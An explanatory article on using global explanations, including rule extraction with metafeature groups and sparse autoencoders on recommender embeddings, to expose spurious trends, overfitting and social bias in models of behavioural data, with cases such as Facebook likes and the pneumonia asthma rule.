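# Using Global Explanations to Find Spurious Trends, Overfitting and Social Bias in Models of Behavioural Data

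## What is a global explanation, and which flaws does accuracy hide?

A global explanation is a readable summary of how a predictive model behaves across all the cases it handles. Lenders, advertisers, retailers and political campaigns use models to predict, for example, whether a person will repay a loan, whether they will click on an ad, or how they vote. These predictions are based on behavioural data, meaning records of what people buy, like, watch and write. Such models often predict well, but some do so for bad reasons, and these can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody can read a formula with fifty thousand terms. Researchers build global explanations partly so that someone who knows the subject can check what a model has learned and object to it.

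### Predicting people from their Facebook likes

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles through an app. The data recorded which of 55,814 pages each volunteer had "liked". In the resulting table, each row is a person, each column is a page, and a cell is 1 if the person liked the page and 0 if not. Each column is a fine-grained feature, meaning a model input that records a single action. Almost all the cells are 0. The mean number of likes per volunteer was 170, about 0.3% of the columns, and the median was 68.

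The researchers compressed the columns into 100 composite ones and fitted standard regression models to those. Given one African American and one white American, the model correctly identified which was which 95% of the time, and given a Democrat and a Republican, 85% of the time. These figures are AUC scores, on which guessing scores 50%, and not the share of all users the model labelled correctly. The study also measured intelligence in 1,350 of the volunteers, and predictions correlated with their test scores at 0.39. Effects of that size seem to be normal for this kind of data. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (2024) summarises meta-analyses that put the correlation between online traces and personality traits at roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

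The pages "Thunderstorms", "The Colbert Report", "Science" and "Curly Fries" were among the best predictors of high intelligence. Kosinski and colleagues remarked that curly fries have no obvious connection to intelligence.

Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) point out in *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* that a list of the most predictive pages explains little of such a model, because each page is relevant to very few people. A page of average popularity has about 178 fans among the 58,466 volunteers. Ten such pages reach at most 1,780 people, or 3%, so the list leaves the predictions for everyone else unexplained. Popular pages reach more people but tend to be weaker clues. Fewer than 5% of the users whom Kosinski and colleagues had labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so for most of them the model had to rely on weaker clues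 such as "Britney Spears".

Ramon and colleagues cite several studies in which dropping most of the columns to keep the model short made predictions worse, because many pages each contribute a little. They therefore count even a linear model, which only adds up weights, as a black box once it has thousands of them.

### What a held-out test can catch

"Curly Fries" might be a real clue, a passing fashion or a fluke. Developers normally check a model by randomly splitting their cases into a training set, which the model learns from, and a held-out test set, which they use to score it. Accuracy is the proportion of cases classified correctly.

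Testing on held-out cases works best against overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training sample that do not recur in new cases. Behavioural data are prone to this. If 0.3% of people like an average page, then about four of the 1,350 people with an intelligence score like it, and all four could have high scores by chance. Among 55,814 pages, some will match any label by chance. A model that gets 99% of its training cases right but only 70% of its test cases has memorised a good deal. Kosinski and colleagues guarded against this by using each tenth of the data in turn as the test set. But the gap between training and test accuracy is a single number for the whole model. It does not identify the pages at fault, and an accident that affects thirty people out of fifty thousand will hardly change it.

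A spurious trend is a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data but has no lasting or meaningful link to it. Held-out accuracy is much worse at revealing spurious trends than at revealing overfitting. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases, and in each set some cue, such as a liked page that belongs to a current craze, agrees with the label 950 times. A model that uses only the cue scores 95% on both sets, so there is no gap to suggest overfitting. A year later the craze is over, the cue agrees with the label in 500 of 1,000 cases, and accuracy falls to 50%, the same as random guessing on a yes-or-no label. A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would have picked this model over one that used durable features and would have scored 90% in both years.

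A test set from a later year or another country would reveal the drop in accuracy, but not the cue responsible for it. Sometimes accuracy does not drop at all. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correlations caused by skewed data collection from those that exist in the world but are irrelevant to the task. Its running example is a model that should tell waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds appear in front of water more often, even in a representative sample, so a model can score well by using the background instead of the bird. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the model is for. Someone has to decide that habitat is irrelevant, and neither the test score nor the training procedure takes that decision into account. Training rewards correct labels however the model arrives at them, and a background is often an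 easier or less noisy cue than a beak.

The third flaw is social bias, where a model treats people differently, or errs more often, depending on their group. These groups are usually defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, gender or religion on which decisions should not depend. Deleting the attribute from the data does not guarantee that the bias is gone, because other inputs can act as proxies that carry the same information. In the Facebook data, people who liked "Hello Kitty" were more likely than others to be African American, so a model with no column for race could still pick up some information about race from that like.

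Overall accuracy averages over groups, so it can hide a large difference between them. If a model is right about 95% of 900 people in one group and 60% of 100 people in another, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. Scoring each group separately reveals the difference, provided that someone has recorded who belongs to which group. It does not help when the labels themselves are unfair. If the labels are loan officers' past decisions, and the officers refused people from one group without good reason, the model is scored as correct each time it reproduces an unfair refusal.

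### The asthma rule

Medicine ran into this before there was any Facebook. In the 1990s a group of American researchers wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on 4,352 others. They asked each model to pick out the patients most likely to survive, at various cut-offs between 10% and 60% of all patients, and counted how many of those patients had died. The eight error rates stayed within 1% of one another. Held-out performance gave almost no reason to prefer any of them. (The test was not perfectly clean, either. A footnote admits that the developers of one model had screened its candidate inputs on all 14,199 cases, test cases included, which can flatter the score.)

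One of the eight was a rule learner, a program whose output is a set of if-then statements. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give this example of a rule: if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk. Their results also show that plain accuracy can mean little when one outcome is rare. With both kinds of error counted equally, the rules scored 89.9% on the test patients, while labelling everybody low risk would have scored 89.6%. The rules labelled 98.9% of the patients low risk and flagged 29 of the 451 who died.

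A later paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), reports the rule that made the project famous. On one of the project's data sets, the rule learner produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than patients in general. A system that used the rule to send asthmatic patients home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

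No held-out test on those records could have revealed the flaw. The test patients had passed through the same hospitals and received the same care, so the asthma rule improved accuracy on them too. Ambrosino and colleagues had already identified the underlying problem, which was that their database held only inpatients. A model could learn from it who survives in hospital, but the doctors needed to know who would survive at home.

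Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each input one weight. The team still decided not to use them on patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could have repaired the asthma problem in several ways, such as deleting that input, but worried that a network nobody could read might contain similar patterns that nobody would know to repair. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma, but as a single weight that a person could find and change.

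Twenty years on, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a readable model of a newer kind:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *y* is the outcome, *g* puts the predicted chance of death on a scale where contributions add up, and $\beta_0$ is the baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of inputs, so a doctor can inspect all of them. The model did slightly better than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 against 0.843), and it again showed the asthma pattern. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which the 1990s project had not noticed. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. The curve for age had a different flaw, a dip in risk above the age of 100. Very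 few patients were older than 95, and Caruana and colleagues attributed the dip to mild overfitting, which would be too small to show up in a test score over thousands of patients.

The case has a weakness as evidence about explanations, though, because the 1990s rules did not describe the neural network. They came from a separate model of the same patients, and the team inferred that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the network must have found it too. That was a reasonable guess, but it covered only the patterns the rule learner found. Caruana's talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) reports that the rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody suspected that the network had learned anything strange about them.

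### Explaining a whole model or a single decision

A surrogate would have closed part of that gap. To build one, you run the complex model on many cases and train a simple model to reproduce its outputs instead of the true labels. When the simple model consists of a few if-then rules, researchers call this rule extraction, which Ramon and colleagues adapt to behavioural data. A surrogate can describe the original model poorly. Its fidelity is the share of cases in which it gives the same label as the original, so at 80% fidelity it gives a different label in one case out of five. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a good surrogate of a bad model should reproduce that model's mistakes.

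Surrogates of this sort are global explanations. A local explanation accounts for one particular output, often through attribution scores, which are numbers saying how much each input contributed to it. In a linear model they are easy to work out. If $x_{ij}$ is 1 when person *i* likes page *j* and $\beta_j$ is the weight of that page, the person's score is

$$s_i = \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}$$

and page *j* contributes $\beta_j$ if the person liked it and nothing otherwise. Caruana and colleagues do the same for hospital patients. For one patient whose predicted chance of readmission within 30 days was 93%, the largest single contribution came from the number of earlier hospital stays.

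Local explanations can reveal a flaw if a reviewer happens to open the right case, but with sparse data that takes luck. A reviewer who reads the explanations for 100 random Facebook users has about a three in four chance of seeing no one who liked a given page of average popularity. Averaging the attribution scores over all users produces a global ranking, but a page that affects the predictions for only 0.3% of users then gets an average score near zero, even if it affects those predictions strongly.

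### A claim and its citation

Ramon and colleagues briefly make the general case for global explanations in their introduction. They write that models built on big data may pick up incorrect trends, overfit, or perpetuate social biases, and that global interpretability lets people verify what a model has encoded. They cite one paper for the three flaws, *Enhancing Transparency and Control When Drawing Data-Driven Inferences About Individuals* (Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2017).

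The citation fits badly. The article is about privacy. According to its abstract, it examines how much information users must hide to block an inference about themselves, and whether firms can make hiding harder. Chen and colleagues' 2015 working paper of the same title describes the method, which looks for the smallest set of likes whose removal would stop the model from drawing a particular conclusion about a user. This is a local explanation. The researchers took the 10% of users with the highest scores for a trait, as an advertiser might, and removed each user's likes, heaviest weight first, until the score fell below the cut-off. On average, they had to remove about seven likes, or about 3% of these users' likes.

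The working paper says that inferences may be wrong through "a lack of data or inadequate models", but it does not test for spurious trends, overfitting or social bias. The closest it comes to a global explanation is a plot that labels the ten likes with the largest weights for one trait. The most relevant result is in the 2016 workshop version, where users wrongly assigned a trait needed to hide 5.6 likes on average, against 9.9 for users classified correctly. For the trait "is Muslim", the figures were about 3 and 28. A wrong inference can therefore depend on about three likes, which fits the suspicion that some of these predictions are based on little data. The evidence for this is weak because, as the working paper points out, wrongly classified users may just be closer to the cut-off.

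None of this makes the claim false. People who read a model of the pneumonia records found a trend that would have been dangerous to act on and a probable case of overfitting. But that model had 46 inputs, and its readers could know that asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. A Facebook model has 55,814 inputs, and it is hard to say who would have the expertise to judge one such as curly fries.

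## How can thousands of sparse features be summarised in a few rules?

More people would have a view on fast-food pages in general than on "Curly Fries" alone, and fifty such pages together reach far more users than any one of them. *Can metafeatures help improve explanations of prediction models* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the preprint discussed above, presents a method that extracts rules based on such groups, called metafeatures. The method uses metafeatures only to explain the black-box model, which still uses every individual page.

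Like lists of top pages, rules built from single pages cover few people unless there are too many of them to read. Ramon and colleagues cite earlier work on text in which the rules copied the model closely but numbered in the hundreds. They limit their own set to 32 rules with at most five conditions each.

### From likes to rules

Ramon and colleagues first trained ordinary models, using logistic regression and random forests (which combine the votes of many decision trees). They used each fifth of the data in turn as the test set and kept part of the rest for choosing settings. Both kinds of model output probabilities, so the researchers chose a cut-off that labels about the same share of people positive as in the training data. If 32% of the training users are women, roughly the top-scoring 32% get the label "female".

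They then replaced the true labels with these predicted ones, as for any surrogate.

The groups can come from people or from the data. For Facebook likes, the researchers had 50 categories that experts had made by hand, and for one set of film ratings they had 18. The other seven data sets had no such categories. For those, and for comparison on the first two, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the big table of likes by the product of two smaller tables:

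$$X \approx LR$$

*X* has a row for each of the *n* people and a column for each of the *m* pages. *L* has *n* rows and only *k* columns, one per group, and gives how strongly each person belongs to each group. *R* has *k* rows and *m* columns, and gives how strongly each page belongs to each group. No entry in *L* or *R* may be negative, so the method can only represent a person by adding groups together. Pages that the same people tend to like end up in the same group.

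A rule could use the numbers in *L* directly, but a condition such as "if the value of this group is above 0.3" has no unit and means little to a reader. Ramon and colleagues therefore assigned each page to the one group where its entry in *R* is largest. They then counted each person's likes in each group and divided by that person's total number of likes. For person *i* and group *g*, with $x_{ij}$ equal to 1 if person *i* likes page *j*, the result is

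$$z_{ig} = \frac{\sum_{j \in g} x_{ij}}{\sum_{j} x_{ij}}$$

This is simply the share of a person's likes that fall in the group. (For text, the inputs are word weights instead of ones and zeros, but the procedure is the same.)

Finally, the researchers fitted a decision tree to these shares. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and each path from the first question to a final label is an if-then rule. Each path has at most five questions, so the tree has at most 32 rules. The researchers tried between 10 and 1,000 groups and kept the number whose rules best matched the model on the validation cases. Groups are too broad to be useful if there are too few, and near-copies of each other if there are too many. A large number of groups doesn't necessarily make the rules harder to understand, because readers only need to understand the groups that appear in the final tree.

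### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts gender from six pages. It adds 1 point each for "IKEA", "Woonblog" and "MADE.com", subtracts 1 each for "Samsung" and "PlayStation", and subtracts 3 for "Audi". It predicts "female" if the total is positive. Suppose also that the factorisation put the three furnishing pages in one group and the other three in another.

| User | Likes | Model's score | Model's label | Share of likes in furnishing |
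|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | IKEA, Woonblog | 2 | female | 100% |
| Bea | Woonblog, MADE.com, Samsung | 1 | female | 67% |
| Cleo | IKEA, MADE.com | 2 | female | 100% |
| Dirk | Samsung, PlayStation | −2 | male | 0% |
| Els | IKEA, PlayStation, Audi | −3 | male | 33% |
| Finn | Audi | −3 | male | 0% |

The tree-building program looks for the question that leaves the purest sets of labels. It measures impurity with the Gini index, which for two labels is $2p(1-p)$, where *p* is the share of "female" labels in the set. For all six users, *p* is one half and the index is 0.5. Asking whether more than half of a user's likes are in furnishing separates the labels perfectly, so the index falls to 0. No question about a single page gets the weighted average of the index below 0.25. Asking about "Woonblog" reaches that value, with a pure set of two (Ann and Bea) and a mixed set of four whose index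 is 0.375.

The rule "more than half in furnishing means female" therefore copies all six of the model's labels.

Another user, Gus, likes "IKEA", "Woonblog" and "Audi". His score is −1, so the model labels him male. Two thirds of his likes are in furnishing, so the rule labels him female. They disagree because the rule counts each like equally, while the model gives "Audi" three times the weight of each of the others. Grouping always loses some information of this kind, and the only way to find out how much is to test the rules on people whose data wasn't used to build them.

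On real Facebook data from Flanders, a rule built from single pages labelled users "female" if they liked the magazine "Flair", Lou Reed, and Angus and Julia Stone. One built from the hand-made categories required more than 2% of a user's likes to be in fashion and more than 2% in food. One built from the factorisation required less than 2% in "Female media", less than 6% in "Cooking" and more than 11% in "Interior design". A single rule is easy to misread outside its tree. Here, users above 2% in "Female media" follow another branch, where the label may also be "female", so the low limit need not mean that such pages make the model less likely to predict "female".

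### Three measures of a good summary

The first measure is fidelity. With $\hat{y}_i$ for the model's label and $y_i^{WB}$ for the label from the rules (WB stands for "white box"), it is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{|\{i : \hat{y}_i = y_i^{WB}\}|}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of cases. It is an average over everybody, so it can be high while the rules describe the model badly for a small group of people.

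The second measure, f-fidelity, looks only at positive labels. Precision is the share of the rules' positive labels that are also positive in the model, and recall is the share of the model's positive labels that the rules recover. Then

$$\text{f-fidelity} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either of the two is low.

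Stability asks whether slightly different data would have produced a different explanation. Ramon and colleagues drew ten bootstrap samples, which are random samples of the training data that can contain the same case more than once. They built a new explanation from each sample and noted the set of features it used. For each pair of explanations they divided the number of features in both by the number in either, a ratio known as the Jaccard coefficient, and averaged over all pairs:

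$$\text{stability} = \frac{2}{B(B-1)} \sum_{v<w} \frac{|F_v \cap F_w|}{|F_v \cup F_w|}$$

*B* is the number of samples and $F_v$ is the set of features in explanation *v*. Ten samples give 45 pairs. If one tree uses furnishing, cooking and technology and another uses furnishing, cooking and fashion, they share two of the four features they use between them, so the pair scores 0.5.

Groups have to be matched across samples, because the factorisation starts afresh on each one and never returns exactly the same groups. The researchers treated two groups as the same if the Jaccard coefficient of their 20 strongest pages was above 0.5, meaning they shared at least 14 pages. The stability measure doesn't account for how a tree uses its features, so two trees that used the same groups to reach opposite conclusions would count as perfectly stable.

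### Results on nine data sets

Ramon and colleagues compared rules based on single features with rules based on groups of features on nine data sets. Three record which films people watched, and the others cover Facebook likes, supermarket purchases, ratings of profiles on the Czech social network Libimseti, pictures on Flickr, tweets about airlines and newsgroup posts. The percentages below are for explanations of logistic regressions, with groups made by non-negative matrix factorisation. Each pair gives the result for single features first, then for groups.

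| Data set | Label to predict | Positive cases | Fidelity | f-fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (943 users) | gender | 71.1 | 72.4 / 75.3 | 82.0 / 84.1 | 5.9 / 5.5 |
| MovieLens (6,040 users) | gender | 28.3 | 75.5 / 78.9 | 34.4 / 57.8 | 8.5 / 75.2 |
| Airline tweets | positive sentiment | 16.1 | 90.5 / 90.8 | 64.0 / 65.5 | 33.1 / 17.7 |
| Facebook | gender | 32.4 | 75.1 / 81.7 | 41.4 / 68.0 | 11.7 / 18.8 |
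| Yahoo films | gender | 71.1 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 85.6 / 86.8 | 22.6 / 18.9 |
| Supermarket | age above or below 30 | 45.2 | 68.7 / 69.4 | 58.3 / 62.2 | 20.4 / 76.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | about atheism | 4.2 | 96.4 / 96.1 | 32.7 / 27.7 | 26.5 / 15.8 |
| Libimseti | gender | 44.5 | 77.2 / 94.5 | 76.7 / 94.1 | 24.3 / 65.4 |
| Flickr | many comments | 36.9 | 63.2 / 83.7 | 0.8 / 78.1 | 38.4 / 38.7 |

Groups gave higher fidelity on eight of the nine data sets, with an average gain of 6.05 percentage points over all nine. With random forests, they gave higher fidelity on all nine, with an average gain of 5.84 points. Groups seem to improve fidelity reliably, but usually by less than the average, because Flickr and Libimseti gained 20 and 17 points while the other seven data sets gained about 2.4 on average.

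Fidelity should also be compared with the score of a useless explanation. On Flickr, the model labels about 63% of pictures negative, so a single rule that labels every picture negative would have a fidelity of about 63%. The rules from single features scored 63.23%, and their f-fidelity of 0.84% shows that they also labelled almost every picture negative. That f-fidelity implies a recall of about 0.4%, so in a test set of 20,000 pictures the rules would have recovered about 30 of the 7,400 that the model labelled positive. Each feature in the Flickr data applies to so few pictures that five questions about single features cover hardly any of them. The rules from groups had an f-fidelity of 78%, so they do identify many of the pictures that the model labelled positive.

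The Facebook result looks more modest under the same comparison. Labelling every user male would match the model about 67.6% of the time, which leaves 32.4 points to explain. The rules from single pages account for about 7.5 of those points, and the rules from groups account for about 14, which is nearly twice as many but still less than half of the total. For the larger MovieLens set, the rules from the 18 hand-made categories had a fidelity of 71.5%, no better than giving everybody the more common label.

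F-fidelity can also mislead, because it depends on which label counts as positive. On the smaller MovieLens set, 71% of users are positive. Labelling every user positive would give a precision of about 71%, a recall of 100% and an f-fidelity of about 83%, which is higher than the 82.0% that the rules from single films achieved. These measures are best reported alongside the score from giving every user the same label.

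Groups improve fidelity much more on some data sets than on others. Ramon and colleagues suspected that the gain depends on how much better the best group splits the model's labels than the best single feature does. They divided the best group's reduction in the Gini index by the best single feature's, and this ratio correlated at 0.81 with the gain in fidelity. The explanation is plausible, but there are only nine points, and the two very large gains could produce much of the correlation.

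### An impossible row, and a warning

Ramon and colleagues also grouped features with singular value decomposition, a related factorisation that allows negative entries, but the figures reported for Libimseti cannot all be right. The journal article and the preprint both give the resulting rules an accuracy of 99.63% on the true labels and a fidelity of 93.12% to the model, whose own accuracy was 82.71%. If the rules are wrong about only 0.37% of users, they can match the model on at most 83.08%, which is the 82.71% that the model gets right plus the 0.37% where both could be wrong. The 99.63% may be a misprint, since the same kind of rules has an accuracy of 87.85% in the corresponding table for random forests.

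The figures for single features are possible but strange. An accuracy of 94.38% and a fidelity of 77.18% would mean that the rules and the model are both wrong on fewer than 0.05% of users. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 1% of users, and rules trained to copy a model should share more of its mistakes than that. The 17-point gain on Libimseti is therefore weak evidence. The main result does not depend on it, though, because Ramon and colleagues repeated their significance test without this data set and the difference in fidelity was still significant at the 5% level.

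They accepted the accuracies as correct and drew a sensible warning from them. If a decision tree with five questions is more accurate than the black box, nobody needs the black box, and explaining it is wasted effort. Developers should compare the two before extracting any rules.

The check is worth making elsewhere in the table too. On the smaller MovieLens set the logistic regression was right about 72.8% of users, against 71.1% for giving everybody the commoner label, so there was very little to explain. On Flickr the rules from groups had an accuracy of 79.7% against the model's 82.3%, and some users might accept that loss in return for a model they can read. On Facebook, by contrast, the rules were right 79.7% of the time and the model 85.2%. There the black box clearly knows something that the rules leave out. (These rules learned from the model's labels. A fairer contest would train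 a small tree on the true labels.)

### Close copies and steady ones

Grouping features did not reliably make explanations more stable. Stability rose on five data sets and fell on four. The article reports an average gain of 8.82 points, but the rows of its table average 15.7, and neither figure is typical. Three data sets, each with only ten groups, gained between 41 and 67 points, while the other six changed by between −15 and +7.

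The number of groups explains most of this. With ten groups, a tree with up to 31 questions will use most of them whatever the sample. If the same ten groups came out every time and each tree used eight of them at random, stability would be about 67%. With 700 groups, as in the airline data, many are nearly equivalent, and a small change in the sample is enough to swap one for another. Fidelity, by contrast, rises with the number of groups up to a point on most data sets, then falls.

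A developer may therefore have to choose between fidelity and stability. For Facebook, 70 groups from non-negative matrix factorisation gave a fidelity of 81.7% and a stability of 18.8%. Ten groups from singular value decomposition gave 78.3% and 65.3%, and the 50 hand-made categories gave 77.7% and 50.4%. Ramon and colleagues tuned for fidelity alone, but someone looking for flaws might well give up three or four points of fidelity for more stability, because a rule about cooking pages that disappears when the sample changes slightly is weak evidence of a flaw in the model. Part of the instability comes from the factorisation, since stability rose to about the level of the hand-made categories when the researchers kept the groups fixed across samples.

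### Who says the groups make sense?

Ramon and colleagues assumed that their groups were meaningful and did not test this on people. They named the groups themselves by reading the 20 pages or films with the largest entries for each. They say that measuring comprehensibility would take experiments with human subjects.

Some group names describe their contents better than others. "Interior design" includes "IKEA", "MADE.com" and "Woonblog", and few people would object. "Tech companies" includes "Samsung" and "Microsoft", but also "BMW Belgium", "Audi" and "Volvo". Among the films, "Crime" includes *Chariots of Fire*, *Titanic* and *Homeward Bound 2*, and "Drama" includes *Muppet Treasure Island* and *A Goofy Movie*. A reader who learns that the model labels users female when at least 3% of their films are dramas would misunderstand which films the rule counts.

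"IKEA" is among the top 20 pages for both "Cooking" and "Interior design", although the method counts each page in only one group, so these lists must come from the table *R* before pages are assigned to groups. A page that helped to name a group may therefore count towards a different one. Anyone who relies on a rule based on these groups should read the pages it actually counts.

### Groups from embeddings

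Non-negative matrix factorisation works on the table of likes. Many recommender systems, which choose the films or products to show a person, instead represent each person as an embedding. An embedding is a short list of numbers, perhaps 64, that a model computes from a person's history so that similar people get similar lists. The individual numbers need not have a meaning, and many are negative, so the factorisation cannot be applied to embeddings directly.

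Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, argue that groups are still recoverable. They assume that each person mixes a few types of behaviour, such as keeping a dog or having a new baby. Suppose an embedding is the average of the embeddings of everything a person bought. Someone whose purchases are 70% for the dog and 30% for the baby will then have, on average, 0.7 times the typical dog-owner embedding plus 0.3 times the typical new-parent one. In general,

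$$u \approx \sum_k w_k d_k$$

where *u* is the person's embedding, $d_k$ is the direction for behaviour *k*, and $w_k$ is its weight, which is zero for most behaviours. For embeddings from transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, this holds only approximately and rests on further assumptions.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such directions. It turns the embedding into a longer list of activations, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the embedding from that list:

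$$\hat{w} = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}u + b), \qquad \hat{u} = W_{dec}\hat{w}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the directions, and each activation is a new feature that a person has to some degree. Training adjusts the numbers in both matrices and in *b* to minimise

$$\|\hat{u} - u\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \hat{w}_j$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding, and the second penalises activation. For example, suppose embeddings have only two numbers and there are three directions: gardening (1, 0), dogs (0, 1) and coffee (0.6, 0.8). A person at (0.6, 0.8) could be represented as 0.6 gardening plus 0.8 dogs, or as 1.0 coffee. Both rebuild the embedding exactly, but the activations add up to 1.4 with two features and 1.0 with one, so training favours the single feature. As in this example, there can be more directions than numbers in the embedding.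 Principal component analysis, an older method, does not allow this because its directions must be at right angles to each other.

*Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the largest few activations and sets the rest to zero. It does this instead of using the penalty, which also shrinks activations that ought to be large and whose strength needs tuning for each recommender. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of why recommenders favour items that are already popular, does the same. Wang and colleagues turned embeddings of 64 numbers into 1,024 features, of which eight are active for any one person, for four recommenders on each of four data sets. One feature from a grocery recommender was active for gluten-free baking mixes, and one from a film recommender was active for *Star Trek* films.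 The recommenders had learned only from identification numbers, not from titles or descriptions.

### Are the names right?

A person or a language model still has to name each feature. Wang and colleagues gave a language model five cases in which the feature was highly active and asked for a one-sentence description. They then tested the description on ten new cases, five with the feature active and five with it inactive, by asking the language model to predict which were which from the description alone. This is a better check than the one Ramon and colleagues used, because a bad description can fail it.

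Out of 672 to 1,024 different names, only 63 to 227 per recommender and data set were right in at least eight of the ten cases. Ten cases are also very few. A coin toss would get eight or more right about 5% of the time, so with a thousand features, more than fifty would succeed by chance alone. Three experts gave the names an average of 3.89 out of 4 for how well they fitted the items, but they rated only names that had already scored above 0.8.

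You can also test whether the method finds the right groups if you already know them. Kozaczuk and colleagues had a language model write purchase histories for 100,000 imaginary customers, each combining two to six of 75 behaviours. They trained a transformer on these histories and a sparse autoencoder on its embeddings. The autoencoder recovered directions close to 73 of the 75 behaviours (97%). K-means, a standard clustering method, recovered 52%, and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent signals, recovered 59%.

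It was less good at working out how much of each behaviour a customer had. Its weights scored 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. Independent component analysis scored 0.53, and the best score any linear method could get was 0.78. The data also suited the method, because the researchers had built every customer as a mixture of a few behaviours, and real customers may not be like that.

Other researchers recently found that, on language models, autoencoders whose directions stay close to random can do as well as fully trained ones. Kozaczuk and colleagues also tested this criticism on the imaginary customers, where the trained version did better except when there were many more features than numbers in the embedding. They did not run this comparison on real data.

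With real film ratings, the autoencoder described audiences in more varied terms than K-means did. When each method described the audience of *Jurassic Park* by its five most characteristic features, K-means produced five versions of mainstream comedy, while the autoencoder's features covered thrillers, action, comedy, sequels and science fiction. The two methods were about equally good at finding the audience that matched a plain-language description.

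One behaviour can also be spread over several features, which researchers call feature splitting. A broad feature can also stop activating for cases that a narrower one covers. For example, a "women's clothing" feature might not activate for dresses because a "dresses" feature does so instead. A reader would then underestimate how much the model relies on women's clothing. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) uses a nested autoencoder to try to prevent this. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the embedding from its first five features alone, then from its first ten, and so on up to fifty, which pushes the early features to stay general.

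Alfasi and colleagues applied the method to a recommender for Amazon's fashion products and found six features that a language model associated with women's clothing, although the training had used no product categories. One of the six was active for items scattered widely across the embedding space, so a clear name does not guarantee a compact group. Multiplying all six by 1.5 raised the share of women's products in the recommendations of 50 users from 53% to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. The researchers see this as evidence that the features have a causal role. The shift is in the expected direction, but it amounts to about half an item in a list of 50, so most of the recommender's handling of women's clothing must depend on something other than these six features.

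### What the rebuilt embedding leaves out

Sparse autoencoders also have a fidelity problem, because the embedding they rebuild only approximates the original. Wang and colleagues put the rebuilt embeddings into the recommenders and measured how well the recommenders still ranked items. For one recommender, the ranking score fell from 0.105 to 0.097 on film data and from 0.158 to 0.121 on music data. Nearly a quarter of the music score therefore depended on something the features do not contain. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, found that using rebuilt embeddings harms some recommenders much more than others, and called the earlier conclusions over-optimistic.

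These studies use the features to search for audiences or adjust recommendations, rather than to write short rules. A list of a thousand names is no easier to understand than a thousand weights. To get a summary like the one Ramon and colleagues produced, you would still have to fit a small tree to the features and measure its fidelity. The tree's errors would add to the autoencoder's.

In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura and Alves (2026) avoid one of these two sources of error by training the recommender with sparse embeddings from the start, so the readable features are the ones the recommender uses. Their embeddings took up a tenth of the space with no loss of accuracy, or a hundredth with a 2.5% loss.

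## How do spurious trends in consumer data come to light?

A short list of rules is only useful if somebody can tell which are wrong. In consumer data, that usually requires knowing how the shop, app or search engine worked at the time, which a table of purchases doesn't show.

In 2000 an online legwear shop, Gazelle.com, volunteered its records for KDD-Cup, a yearly data-mining competition. One task was to describe the customers who spent more than $12 on an average order. *KDD-Cup 2000 Organizers’ Report* (Kohavi, Brodley and colleagues, 2000) reports that many contestants found a link between heavy spending and whether a customer had agreed to receive email from the shop. A plot of the answers against time shows that they varied sharply, because Gazelle had changed the default answer on its form twice. The answer therefore partly recorded when somebody had registered, and over the same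 weeks the shop was attracting different kinds of customers as it ran a television advertisement and several promotions. Without the plot, it would be easy to make up another reason for the link, for example that loyal customers like to hear about new stock.

An analyst can test a rule like this by asking whether there is a reason for the link, whether it will last, whether it holds in another population, and whether the input was available before the outcome.

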